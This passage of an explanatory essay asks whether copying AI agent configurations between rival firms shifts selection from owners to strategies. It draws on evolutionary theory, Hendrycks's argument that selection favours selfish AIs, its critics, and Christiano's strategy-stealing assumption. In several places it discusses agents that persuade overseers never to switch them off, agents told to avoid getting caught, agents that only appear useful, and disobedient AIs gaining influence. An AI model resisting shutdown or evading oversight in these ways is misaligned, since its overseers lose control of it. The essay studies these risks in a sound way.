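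Copying did well in the tournament because individuals usually chose the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw mostly good ones. Rogers's copiers lack this advantage because they copy at random. But the successful entries depended on others to make discoveries, and the highest-ranked strategies tended to earn less when the whole population used the same strategy.

Owners can avoid Rogers's result by copying first and experimenting only if the copy fails, a strategy that Magnus Enquist and colleagues studied in 2007. If all the furniture firms did this, every firm would have had the right configuration last month, so a copy would fail only in the one month in five when conditions had just changed. Average profit would be 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $600, or $920. This assumes that a firm can test a copy immediately and at no cost. The assumption may fit AI agents better than human sales teams,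 because an owner can test a copied configuration on last month's enquiries before using it with customers.

Lead time and licence income can also keep firms experimenting. If being first brings an experimenter an extra $100 a month from new customers, copiers have to be right 70% of the time to earn as much as experimenters. They are right that often when 58% of firms experiment, and every firm then earns $700. The extra income would be smaller if rivals could copy within days.

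Suppose instead that each copier pays a licence fee of $100 a month, which the experimenters share equally. About 71% of firms then experiment, and every firm earns about $640 because the copies are more often up to date. A fee high enough to stop all copying would undo this gain, because every firm would pay for its own experiments and earn $600 again.

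## Does selection then act on strategies rather than owners?

Suppose all three of Firm A's rivals copy its agent before any customers leave. Every firm still has a quarter of the market, but four firms now run a configuration that only one ran before. Selection then acts on configurations in the sense that they pass from firm to firm, as ordinary business procedures did before AI. But it still acts on firms too, because as long as owners copy whoever earns the most, a configuration spreads by making its owner look successful.

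### Two questions in one phrase

A hawk with unusually sharp eyes catches more mice than other hawks and raises more chicks, so genes for sharp eyes become more common. There are two good answers to what the "unit of selection" is here. One is the hawk, because it caught the mice. The other is the gene, because it lasts in the form of copies, while the hawk dies and passes only half of its genes to each chick.

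Richard Dawkins named the two roles in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The gene is a replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The hawk is a vehicle, which carries replicators and helps them multiply. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word interactor, because a hawk is more than a container. An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure there makes some replicators multiply faster than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), biologists have long disputed the level at which selection occurs, and some mean copying while others mean the encounter with the environment.

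Dawkins came to think that only replicators ultimately mattered, and wrote that he had coined the word vehicle "not to praise it but to bury it". A biologist who tracks gene frequencies can perhaps ignore the hawks that carry the genes. But predicting who will own the furniture trade requires tracking the firms too, because a count of configurations doesn't show who gets the money.

An AI configuration is clearly a replicator by Dawkins's definition, and *Darwin's LLMs*, a short online essay, makes the same point about AI models in general. But the most obvious interactor is still the firm.

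### What counts as a copy

Dawkins's definition leaves open how good a copy has to be. In 2000 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more careful definition, under which Y is a replicate of X if Y resembles X in some relevant respects and X helped produce Y in a way that accounts for the resemblance. This definition helps classify the ways a rival can end up with an agent like Firm A's.

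| What the rival does | What resembles the original | Did the original cause it? | What has replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Firm A's folder | Every character | Yes | The instructions |
| Trains its own model on Firm A's replies | Replies to similar enquiries | Yes | The tendency to reply that way |
| Watches Firm A and writes its own rules | Whatever the rival noticed | Yes | Part of the strategy |
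| Rents the model that Firm A rents | The model, which is the same one | Only the decision to rent it | The choice of supplier |
| Finds the same discount independently | The discount | No | Nothing |

The distilled model is the least like a gene. The student's weights may have nothing in common with the teacher's, and the two models are alike only in what they do. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) say in *The Firm as an Interactor* that human habits pass between people in the same way. One person copies another's behaviour until it becomes a habit, and their brains don't need to be similar.

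They point out that someone who learns from behaviour may also pick up whatever was influencing it at the time. Suppose Firm A runs short of oak in March, so its agent steers customers towards pine. A rival that trains on the March conversations gets an agent that is reluctant to sell oak, even in June, when both firms have plenty. A rival that copies the folder gets the instruction to check the stock, so its agent sells oak again once there is enough. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, which publicised a 2026 paper on AI that evolves, expects such AI to inherit acquired traits too.

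Selection doesn't require exact copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats exact replication as a special case of a looser condition, which is that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. Animal breeders express this as

R = h²S

where S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, h² is the fraction of that difference that carries over to the offspring, and R is how far the average moves. Suppose sales agents take ten minutes on average to answer a customer, and every firm copies agents that take four minutes. S is then −6. If the firms copy files exactly, h² is 1 and the new average is four minutes. If they distil the faster agents and keep half the difference, the average falls to seven. If they merely watch and keep a tenth of it, the average falls to 9.4. Poor copying slows selection down, and stops it only when so little carries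 over that a copy is no better than a guess.

### The argument that selection has shifted

A copied configuration can outlive any owner, spread without any owner growing, and run for whoever has the files. This makes owners look like its temporary holders.

Web browsers are a real example. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft released the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now offers its customers Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Microsoft is still in business but its old browser design has almost disappeared, so a count of companies would miss most of the change.

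Configurations do outlive their owners, but this proves little, because every successful replicator outlives its carriers. Genes outlive the hawks that carry them, but they still depend on those hawks to catch mice. Dawkins lists long life, along with fertility and accurate copying, among the qualities of a good replicator, and copying does help configurations last longer. If each furniture firm has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, a configuration that only one firm uses has the same chance of disappearing. If four firms use it, the chance that all four fail that year is one in ten thousand, assuming their failures are independent. They may not be, since a flaw in the configuration could ruin all four. None of this explains why some configurations spread and others don't in the first place.

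The point about spreading without growth is more interesting, because whether it involves selection depends on what one counts. Suppose two rivals copy Firm A and no firm changes size. If we count firms, as the split between growth and copying does, selection is zero, because every firm's relative growth w is 1. But we could count running configurations instead. The market starts with one quick configuration and three cautious ones. It ends with three quick ones, all descended from Firm A's, and one cautious one. The quick configuration's w is therefore 3, while the cautious ones average one third. The covariance is

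0.25 × 3 − 0.25 = 0.5

which is the whole of the rise from 25% to 75%. The same event contains no selection in one set of accounts and nothing but selection in the other. To some extent, then, "selection has shifted to strategies" just reports a change in what someone has decided to count.

Why the rivals copied is a question about causes, not accounting. If they copied Firm A because it was winning orders, then the firm's dealings with its customers caused its configuration to multiply, which makes the firm an interactor in Hull's sense. Hodgson and Knudsen agree. They take both growth and copying as evidence that the firm is the interactor, because a profitable firm's procedures spread either way.

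But rivals can also choose an agent without looking at any other firm's profits. An owner might try several agents on last month's enquiries and keep the best, or pick a model from a public leaderboard. The agent's own performance then determines whether it spreads, so the agent is both replicator and interactor. This is unusual in biology today, but Hodgson and Knudsen think it was probably true of the first molecules that copied themselves.

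Selection can shift from owners to strategies when owners test agents directly instead of judging them by the profits of the firms that use them. Owners often have good reason to do this, because a test removes the effect of Firm A's cheap warehouse or loyal customers. But a test on last month's data can't show how customers and competitors would respond to the new agent, so most owners will probably keep watching each other's results too.

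### Firms had replicators before AI

In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. A routine is an organisation's readiness to act in a certain way when prompted, such as sending any discount request to a manager. It still exists at the weekend, when nobody is at work, because the staff can resume it on Monday. If routines were already replicators, AI configurations have taken over an existing role.

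Hodgson and Knudsen tried to say precisely when a firm is the interactor for its routines. Write p(i, j) for the probability that i comes to an end if j does, and ε for a small number. A firm w has to meet at least four conditions:

- p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε for each of its routines r, so the routines almost certainly end with the firm.
- Each routine is part of the firm and acts on the outside world through it.
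- p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε for any other replicator or interactor x, so neither depends on the other to survive.
- The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can expect to have.

They conclude that an ordinary firm passes. A sales team usually fails, because it tends to break up if the firm closes. A salesperson's personal skills aren't among the firm's routines, since the salesperson can take them to another job.

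A firm that relies on an AI agent meets these conditions less well. If Firm A closes, its human sales routines end when the staff leave, but its instruction files can survive because the people winding up the business can sell them. The model it rents depends even less on the firm, since the developer will go on renting it to everyone else, much like the salesperson who moves to another job. The third condition can also fail in the opposite direction, because if Firm A has built its whole business around one model, it may not survive if the developer withdraws that model.

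Takeovers are another difference. Hodgson and Knudsen cite research suggesting that teams and routines rarely survive a merger intact, partly because the buyer often replaces the old firm's culture with its own. A company that bought Firm A could keep the agent running from the same files on the day of the sale. It wouldn't have to persuade anyone to stay, though it would still have to connect the agent to its own stock and prices.

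Copying therefore makes a configuration's survival depend less on its owner's, though how much less varies by layer. If Firm A fails, its notes on its customers may still disappear with it, but a model it rented is hardly affected. Copying also removes a difference between owners that selection can act on. Once all four firms run the same agent, the agent can't explain why one of them grows. Selection among the firms continues, but it acts on what they haven't copied, such as their capital, their customers and how quickly they adopt a better agent. If slow adopters keep losing business, most of the remaining firms may be ones that are good at copying.

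### Three ways in which owners might be interchangeable

The last part of the argument was that a configuration can run for anyone. This seems to make owners interchangeable, but "interchangeable" can mean at least three things here, and they don't follow from one another.

| Meaning | Where it is true | Where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Any owner can run the strategy | Instructions for a model that anyone can rent | An agent that needs one firm's customer records |
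| Owners' aims make no difference to what it does | A copied agent with its goals already written in, which nobody edits | An agent that takes its goals from each new owner |
| Its spread doesn't depend on owners doing well | An agent that comes free with popular accounting software | An agent that rivals copy after seeing the originator's profits |

A strategy that any owner can run may still serve each owner's own aims. In Anthropic's office market, the same Claude model worked for both sides, trying to lower prices for buyers and raise them for sellers. Similarly, a charity that furnishes homeless shelters could copy Firm A's agent and write its own goals into the file, which would let the agent sell beds to shelters at a loss. If the charity instead copied the whole folder, including a rule against selling below cost, the agent would be just as portable but would treat a shelter like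 any other customer.

A strategy that can run anywhere still depends on its owners' success. Any furniture firm could use Firm A's agent, but its rivals want it because Firm A is winning orders. If Firm A had gone bankrupt using the same agent, they wouldn't have copied it.

The agent that comes with accounting software, by contrast, spreads when the software sells, and many firms may never check whether it earns them anything. A firm could even stop the agent from selling below cost and otherwise run it as the firm wished, so the owner's aims would greatly affect what the agent did but hardly affect how it spread.

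### When replicators move between hosts

Biologists have studied in parasites what happens when a replicator's success stops depending on its carrier's. Some parasites pass only from parent to offspring, so they need their host to survive and breed. Others pass between unrelated hosts and can do more damage and still succeed, as long as the damage helps them spread.

Suppose a mild parasite infects two new hosts a week and its host lives for ten weeks, for a total of 20 new infections. A harsher strain infects six a week but kills its host in five weeks, for a total of 30, so it spreads faster. If the parasite can pass only to the host's young, and a host has two young every five weeks, the mild strain infects four new hosts and the harsher strain infects two.

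Sharon Messenger, Ian Molineux and James Bull tested this in 1999 with f1, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* without killing it. An infected bacterium grows more slowly and releases new viruses, and when it divides, its daughter cells inherit the infection. The researchers alternated periods in which the virus could pass only to daughter cells with periods in which it had to infect new bacteria. The daughters-only periods were eight times as long in one of the two treatments as in the other. In the treatment with shorter daughters-only periods, where the viruses had to infect new hosts more often, they evolved to produce more copies of themselves and do more harm to their hosts.

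A configuration that spreads only when its owner opens new branches is like a virus that spreads only when its host cell divides. If it ruins the owner, no more branches will open and it will stop spreading. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers an even closer tie, in which parents' AI devices pass their algorithms on to their children's devices. People and their AI could then become parts of a single evolving individual, because what helped one would help the other. Copying between rival firms weakens the tie between a configuration and its owner, because once a rival has Firm A's files, the configuration can keep spreading even if Firm A does badly.

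The comparison with infection fails at an important point, because owners choose what to copy based on its apparent success, while hosts don't choose what infects them. If an agent visibly loses money for Firm A, its rivals won't want it, however easily they could copy its files. This payoff-biased imitation therefore restores much of the protection that hosts lose when a parasite can move between them.

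Selection doesn't protect owners from harm that they can't see in time. Suppose an agent wins orders by promising ten-year guarantees that the firm can't afford to honour, and the first claims arrive after six months. If the number of firms using the agent doubles every month, 64 firms will have it by the time those claims arrive. A harmful trait can spread whenever owners copy it before its harm appears. An owner who waits a year before copying would avoid this harm, but might lose customers to owners who didn't wait.

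Owners also aren't protected against a strategy that harms them but harms their rivals more, like the one that spread among the three desk sellers. Such a strategy can spread when its owner does better than the neighbours, even if that owner does badly. Harm to outsiders, such as river pollution, may not affect the comparison at all.

### Copying is faster than replacement

Anthropologists faced a similar question when they tried to explain large-scale human cooperation. Darwin had suggested that a tribe whose members helped one another would defeat and replace other tribes, spreading its helpful customs. But tribes don't disappear very often, which is a problem for this explanation.

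In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated the speed of this process from anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea, where a defeated group typically broke up and its survivors joined others. Roughly 2% to 31% of groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. At those rates, a custom that helped its group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through groups with the custom replacing groups without it.

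A later simulation, in Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010), *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, gave a similar result. It started with 50 groups of 1,000 people, one of which had the helpful custom. Each group without the custom had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, and people from a single surviving group then took over the empty land. The custom spread through most of the population over 500 simulated years. This fits a simple calculation that ignores luck and exchanges between living groups. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it starts at 1 to 49 and grows by 1.5% a year, so the custom reaches half the groups in about 260 years and nine tenths in about 400.

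Copying can be much quicker. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, modelled people who copy successful neighbours, so that a helpful custom can spread without any group dying out. Their model needs a custom that pays only once enough people in the group follow it. Suppose villagers can turn out to repair a shared irrigation channel, and that once repairing is common they fine anyone who stays at home. In the version that Boyd and colleagues give in the later paper, if a fraction x of the village does repairs, those who don't earn w₀ and those who do earn w₁:

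w₀ = 1 + gx

w₁ = 1 + s(x − x̃) + gx

Here g is how much the repairs benefit everybody, s is how strongly the village rewards whichever custom is common, and x̃ is the share at which both customs earn the same. With g = 1, s = 0.2 and x̃ = 0.25, the earnings are as follows.

| Share doing repairs | Those who don't | Those who do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Everyone | 2.00 | 2.15 |

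In a village without the custom, nobody gains by starting alone, even though a village where everyone does repairs is more than twice as rich. But people there can see the richer village across the valley and copy what its villagers do. A villager copies someone with probability ½[1 + β(w₂ − w₁)], where w₁ is now the villager's own earnings, w₂ is the other person's, and β sets how much the difference matters. With β = 0.5, a villager who earns 1.00 and meets someone who earns 2.15 copies that person 79% of the time. Once a quarter of the village has copied the custom, repairing pays within the village too, and the rest follow. People in the next village can then copy the custom from this one.

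This chain reaction happens only if people look mainly at a few neighbouring villages. If outsiders come at random from 500 villages, just one in 499 will be from the village with the custom, which is too few to bring any other village to the threshold of a quarter. Boyd and colleagues find that the custom then stays where it started. Firms can study competitors anywhere in the world, but they don't pick them at random, so this obstacle may matter less to them. A firm may still gain nothing from copying a successful foreign strategy if, like a common order format, it works only when most local firms share it. Firm A's quick discounts have no such threshold, so a single rival can profit by copying them.

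Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this is really group selection, since the custom appears to spread inside each village because it benefits individuals. In terms of the two roles that Dawkins and Hull separated, the village is the interactor when the custom is first copied, because the success of the whole village attracts the copiers. Once a quarter of the next village has adopted the custom, its advantage to individuals is enough to spread it further. The whole process can happen without any village growing, shrinking or dying.

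Boyd and colleagues were answering critics, chiefly Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, whose models showed that copying can also make cooperation harder to evolve. They disagree mostly about how strong copying is compared with the mixing of groups. In one of the simulations, when copying was weak, outside influences made the villages more alike, and differences between villages made up only about a fifth of all variation. When copying was strong, most villages stayed almost entirely with one variant or the other, and the figure was about four fifths. Similarly, owners who copy local leaders can keep two towns' markets different, while owners who all copy one world leader will tend to erase the differences that selection among markets needs.

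Copying is faster than replacement but tests a custom less thoroughly. A tribe that survives for two centuries has lived with nearly all the consequences of its customs, while a neighbour who copies them after one good harvest has seen very few of those consequences. The same is true of a firm that copies Firm A after one good quarter.

### Does selection favour AI that spreads itself?

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, a much stronger claim than that strategies spread by copying. In his account, companies with weaker designs will copy those with stronger ones, and AI generations may pass in minutes where human ones take decades. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects the most influential AIs to be selfish too. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether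 or not the AI intends to.

Some of the mechanisms he describes require disobedience, such as agents that persuade their overseers never to switch them off. Others would work with perfectly faithful agents. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. An agent that only appears useful may also spread. In these cases the winning trait comes from an owner's instruction or mistake and does not depend on an AI wanting anything.

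In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions but argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variation consists mostly of small accidental changes, each individual inherits only from its parents, and nobody plans the result. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large deliberate changes, companies borrow freely from competitors, and people decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to dog breeding. Many breeds are gentle and obedient rather than selfish because breeders wanted those traits and kept aggressive dogs from reproducing.

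They also claim that natural selection "loses traction" when companies share improvements so freely that their lines of descent become tangled. Bacteria give us reason to doubt this, because they constantly exchange genes with unrelated neighbours, and antibiotic resistance genes have spread between species this way under very strong selection. Tangling makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it may help selection act on the parts that move between lineages. For AI, that would weaken selection among companies or whole models, and could strengthen it on portable pieces such as a prompt, a tool or a training method.

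The point about foresight is stronger, at least against the claim that AIs will come to pursue their own survival. Customers don't want an agent that refuses to be switched off, and developers try to remove such behaviour when they find it. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as an example of competition making a technology safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that a bred AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed one to kill, and they share Hendrycks's fear of AIs that reproduce without human control.

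Foresight gives much less protection when each owner sees only its own part of the market. The desk sellers all chose deliberately and still ended up with a price none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce outcomes nobody intended, and they rely on consumers, regulators and liability law to improve those outcomes. These checks work for plane crashes, which everyone hears about, but less clearly for faithful agents whose harm arrives late or falls on people who are neither customers nor competitors.

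A second exchange, in 2026, was about who does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. They object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. They think selection is closer to the ecosystem scenario when anyone can download a model or an agent template and change it, because many users, hobbyists and competitors then decide what spreads.

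Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeders can judge a complicated AI only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 enquiries. An owner who tests it on 1,000 old enquiries before copying it has a 90% chance of missing the mistake. If 1,000 firms then adopt it and each handles 1,000 enquiries a day, the mistake will happen about 100 times a day. Plant breeders have had the same trouble. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous because their breeders did not know which genes they were carrying along.

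Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that selection by many separate owners is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without any central plan, and those crops still count as domesticated. Boudry thinks that having many selectors even makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over, just as different owners bred dogs in different directions. But that depends on the owners wanting different things, as shepherds and duchesses did when they bred sheepdogs and lapdogs. Furniture firms in the same town all want the next order, so even if each firm selects its own AI, they may all end up with much the same one.

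## Does copying protect owners' power and purposes, or empty them?

People who wanted dogs for different purposes chose different dogs, but owners of AI agents may have different purposes and still choose the same agent, because more money helps with nearly any purpose. A firm that wants to get rich and a charity that furnishes homeless shelters could both use Firm A's agent to sell desks, then spend the profits differently. If that is generally true, owners can copy one another's methods indefinitely and keep their market shares and purposes.

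### The hopeful argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives this hope a general form, for people competing with AIs that have aims of their own. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. If an AI that wants paperclips gets rich by building factories, people can build the same factories and keep the money.

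The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Strategy-stealing doesn't require literal theft. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

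Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* makes a case for expecting people to keep their share. Taylor considers games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat every player alike. In Christiano's example, a disobedient AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. The people divide into 99 groups, and each group chooses its moves in the same way as the AI. Each group then expects the same share as the AI, so the AI expects 1% of the total and the people expect 99%. More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can guarantee itself an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, provided it knows how the others choose.

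The same symmetry applies to rival owners. If 100 firms of equal size use the same agent in the same way, each can expect 1% of the market, whether its owner wants to build parks or buy yachts.

But an owner can keep its expected share and still end up with nothing. If the 100 firms drew lots and the winner took everything, each would still have an expected share of 1% before the draw, but 99 of the 100 aims would disappear. Something similar happened to the two equally good owners whose improvements depended on a coin toss. This risk matters less in Christiano's example, where people might not mind much which of them wins as long as the AI doesn't.

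Minorities also have no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number from 1 to k, and only those who name the majority's number share the prize. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and tell only its members. An outsider has a 1 in k chance of guessing it, so if k is 1,000 the majority takes practically everything. Three of the four furniture firms might do this to Firm A if they controlled the trade association that sets the format for electronic orders and kept changing it without notice. The theorem guarantees even a coalition with 60% of the players only half of the total, and a commenter on Taylor's post showed that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds can't get more than that.

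Taylor also points out that the best move usually depends on a player's circumstances. A firm in a port can't use the delivery plan of a firm in the mountains, but it can copy that firm's way of turning circumstances into a plan. An AI agent may be easier to copy in this way than a human manager, because the same files can produce a different plan in each place.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful starting point, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people may be unable to build powerful AI that does what they want. Agents that obey their owners perfectly remove that problem, but several of the others could still affect those owners.

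| What goes wrong | Example among furniture firms | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Some aims are easier to combine | Two owners who want only money can merge and divide the profit by a formula. Owners who want a park and a museum must agree on what to build | Probably not a big problem |
| Institutions follow what they can measure | A firm pays its managers by sales, because nobody can measure the good that a park does | A real problem, but less worrying than disobedient AI |
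| Some owners make threats | An owner who could live without the shared warehouse threatens to burn it down | Possibly a big problem |
| Some owners are reckless | An owner saves money by leaving out the fire doors | Probably not a big problem |
| Some aims are easier to sell | Advertisers convince the park builder that a bigger showroom would be better | Matters even before AI is powerful |

The assumption applies to groups of similar size, so it doesn't cover a small owner facing a large one. A firm with half the market can operate like fifty small firms if that works better, but a small firm can't copy everything a large one does. It can't afford to train a leading model, for instance, even if it knows exactly how. Suppose two owners run identical agents, but one is twice as big and gets discounted computing power, so it grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10%. The smaller owner's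 share of their combined business falls from a third to a fifth in 40 years.

Threats break the symmetry in a different way, because copying a threat doesn't cancel it. Suppose two owners share a warehouse, and each earns $1 million a year from it. The first threatens to burn it down unless the second pays $300,000 a year. If the second pays, the first earns $1.3 million a year and the second earns $0.7 million. If the second makes the same threat instead and neither backs down, the warehouse burns and their shares are equal again, but at zero.

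In Christiano's version, 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the large group has no matching threat. Police and courts can stop such threats between furniture firms, so the assumption should hold better inside a country with working laws than between countries that nobody can punish.

Some owners could copy a winning strategy but refuse to. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a competitor who is willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents aren't. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or exploitation that only some owners mind. Christiano concedes that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably do violate the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the scrupulous majority can agree to crush anyone without such scruples.

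Commenting on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai suggested that a rival might exploit such scruples by deliberately building a great deal of suffering into its strategy, so that decent competitors wouldn't copy it. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear whether this was possible. If it is, an owner could use cruelty to protect a configuration as effectively as secrecy does, without needing a court to enforce the protection.

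### Does the owner have to understand the strategy?

Dai's main objection is that an obedient AI, which keeps to what its owner wants in the short term, mistakes included, may do worse than one that plans far ahead for a fixed goal. Owners who insist on understanding what their agent does also can't adopt a strategy that is too subtle for them to follow. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may realise that the program is getting into better positions and still have no way to respond except to hand every move to another program designed only to win.

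Christiano answered that an owner's AI could use whatever method a rival had used to find its strategy, so it wouldn't need to watch the rival and imitate it. He said an owner could tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than give it a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. Dai asked what would happen if the owner didn't realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano thought that an owner who expected rivals' resources to prove more useful would want its AI to gather the same ones, so a good AI would. He then left the discussion for lack of time.

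That reply seems right about keeping up, but owners would have to give up a lot of supervision to follow it. Firm A took a small step when it stopped requiring a manager to approve discounts. An owner who takes every such step is left with one broad instruction and whatever results the owner can check. This may work well if the agent is faithful and understands what the owner would object to, but if a faithful agent misjudges the owner, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

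Dai also distinguished the claim that people can match their rivals' influence from the claim that this influence will get them most of what they want. Copying could make the first true without making the second true.

### The owner who wanted parks

Suppose Owner W wants wealth for its own sake and Owner P wants to build public parks. Each starts with $10 million and copies the same strategy, which earns 10% a year and reinvests everything. After 30 years each has $174 million, half of their combined wealth, as the symmetry argument implies. But P has built no parks, and an observer couldn't tell from the two firms' behaviour which owner wanted them.

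If P instead spends a quarter of its annual earnings on parks, it grows by 7.5% a year. After 30 years it has $88 million, a third of the combined wealth, and after a century it has 9%. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson makes the general point that people who build a useful bridge at the expense of their own long-term growth have to accept that behaviour like theirs will make up a shrinking part of the future.

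A shrinking share may not be much of a loss. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes competitors who run out of resources and die out from those who survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. P is in the second group. Its yearly spending on parks rises from $250,000 to about $2 million, which will pay for many more trees and gardeners. But the supply of land is limited. If land prices keep pace with the owners' combined wealth, P could have bought half the land at the start but can afford only a third after 30 years. Bostrom considers even a shrinking share a disaster when the faster-growing competitors use up resources that others would have put to better use. He also doubts that a group whose share is shrinking could defend its property forever.

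P can limit its loss by spending once instead of every year. If it puts $2.5 million into parks at the start and reinvests the rest, its share drops to 43% and stays there. Christiano discusses a similar one-time loss for people who care about more than the long run. In his example, people with 99% of resources devote only a tenth of them to influencing the future, while an AI with 1% devotes everything and could end up with about 10% of the influence. He thinks a majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

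### Waiting until growth slows

P could instead reinvest everything now and build its parks later. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes groups that might compete hard until they were safe from their rivals and only then turn to what they valued. It is hard for P to know when to stop, because as long as reinvestment earns 10%, stopping costs just as much next year as it does this year. In the table, P has half the wealth when it stops, and then spends all its earnings on parks while W keeps reinvesting.

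| Yearly return on reinvestment | P's share 30 years after it stops |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 43% |

Once returns have fallen to 1%, perhaps because there are no new customers to win, P can build parks for a generation and fall only slightly behind, provided it can keep what it owns. Assadi thinks that defence could be strong enough in the distant future to let groups ignore their competitors, and gives the Andaman Islands as a possible precedent. Hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life, possibly because farmers didn't yet have ships that could reach the islands.

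P also has to keep wanting parks. After 50 years of reinvesting, it may have promoted only managers who are good at growth, and they may see no reason to stop reinvesting. Carlsmith describes this as a pressure to value for its own sake what was once only a means. Bostrom imagines survivors who have lost their other inclinations or must keep them "perpetually suppressed" to stay competitive.

P could instruct a faithful agent to start building parks when returns fall below 2%, and the instruction wouldn't fade with time as a founder's wishes do. Assadi expects that advanced AI could preserve even complicated values indefinitely, by checking copies for errors and undoing any drift. But whoever controls P can cancel the instruction, so a rival could stop the parks just by changing that person's mind. Christiano is less troubled by values changing from one generation to the next. A 16th-century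 noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, and Christiano thinks later generations may well have been wiser.

### What the owners could agree on

P wouldn't have to wait if both owners accepted a limit on reinvestment. Whether W would agree depends on how much the competition harms it. Carlsmith separates competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race, from competition in which one side wins because of what it values. Agreements can in principle end the first kind, since everyone wants it to stop.

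Suppose that W and P would each earn 12% a year, but each spends two percentage points on advertising that cancels out the other's. If they stop advertising, each has two points to use elsewhere. P might insist on a deal in which each owner reinvests one point and gives the other to a parks fund. Both would then grow by 11% a year instead of 10%, so after 30 years each would have $229 million instead of $174 million. Their shares would stay equal, and the town would get its parks. W would pay for half of them because it would still end up richer than if both had kept advertising.

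This works only because W wants to be rich. If it wanted only to be richer than P, a deal that left their shares equal would be worth nothing to it. Carlsmith's extreme case is the "locust", a value system devoted only to growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Two ordinary rivals racing to settle other galaxies would gladly agree not to burn most of what they found as fuel, but locusts like burning it. Others could stop locusts only by preventing their creation or limiting their growth by force. That prospect frightens Carlsmith because a power able to do this could also become a tyranny or end progress. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control.

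In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that it was "a little cheat-sy" to choose the rival values that make the problem hardest. Most real owners want money for some purpose and will pay to avoid waste. His milder examples, such as competitors with fewer scruples or less patience for reflection, are probably a better guide to what owners will face.

An agreement also has to cover everyone who matters. If a third owner of equal size stays out of the parks deal and reinvests the full 12%, it will be twice as large as W or P after 80 years. Bostrom argues that local limits fail because competition starts again between those who accept them and those who don't. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance.

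Assadi is more hopeful about agreements without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. But fishers can see every boat that enters their waters. If newcomers can download last month's best agent and compete at once, the members of an agreement may not know whom to include. The easy copying that protects owners' shares would then make limits harder to keep.

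### Keeping resources, keeping a choice and getting what they want

P's fortunes look different depending on which of these one asks about.

| What happens | Does P keep its share? | Can P afford to change course? | Are there parks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reinvest everything and returns stay high | Yes | Only by losing ground quickly | No |
| P spends a quarter of its earnings every year | No | Yes, with less and less influence | Yes |
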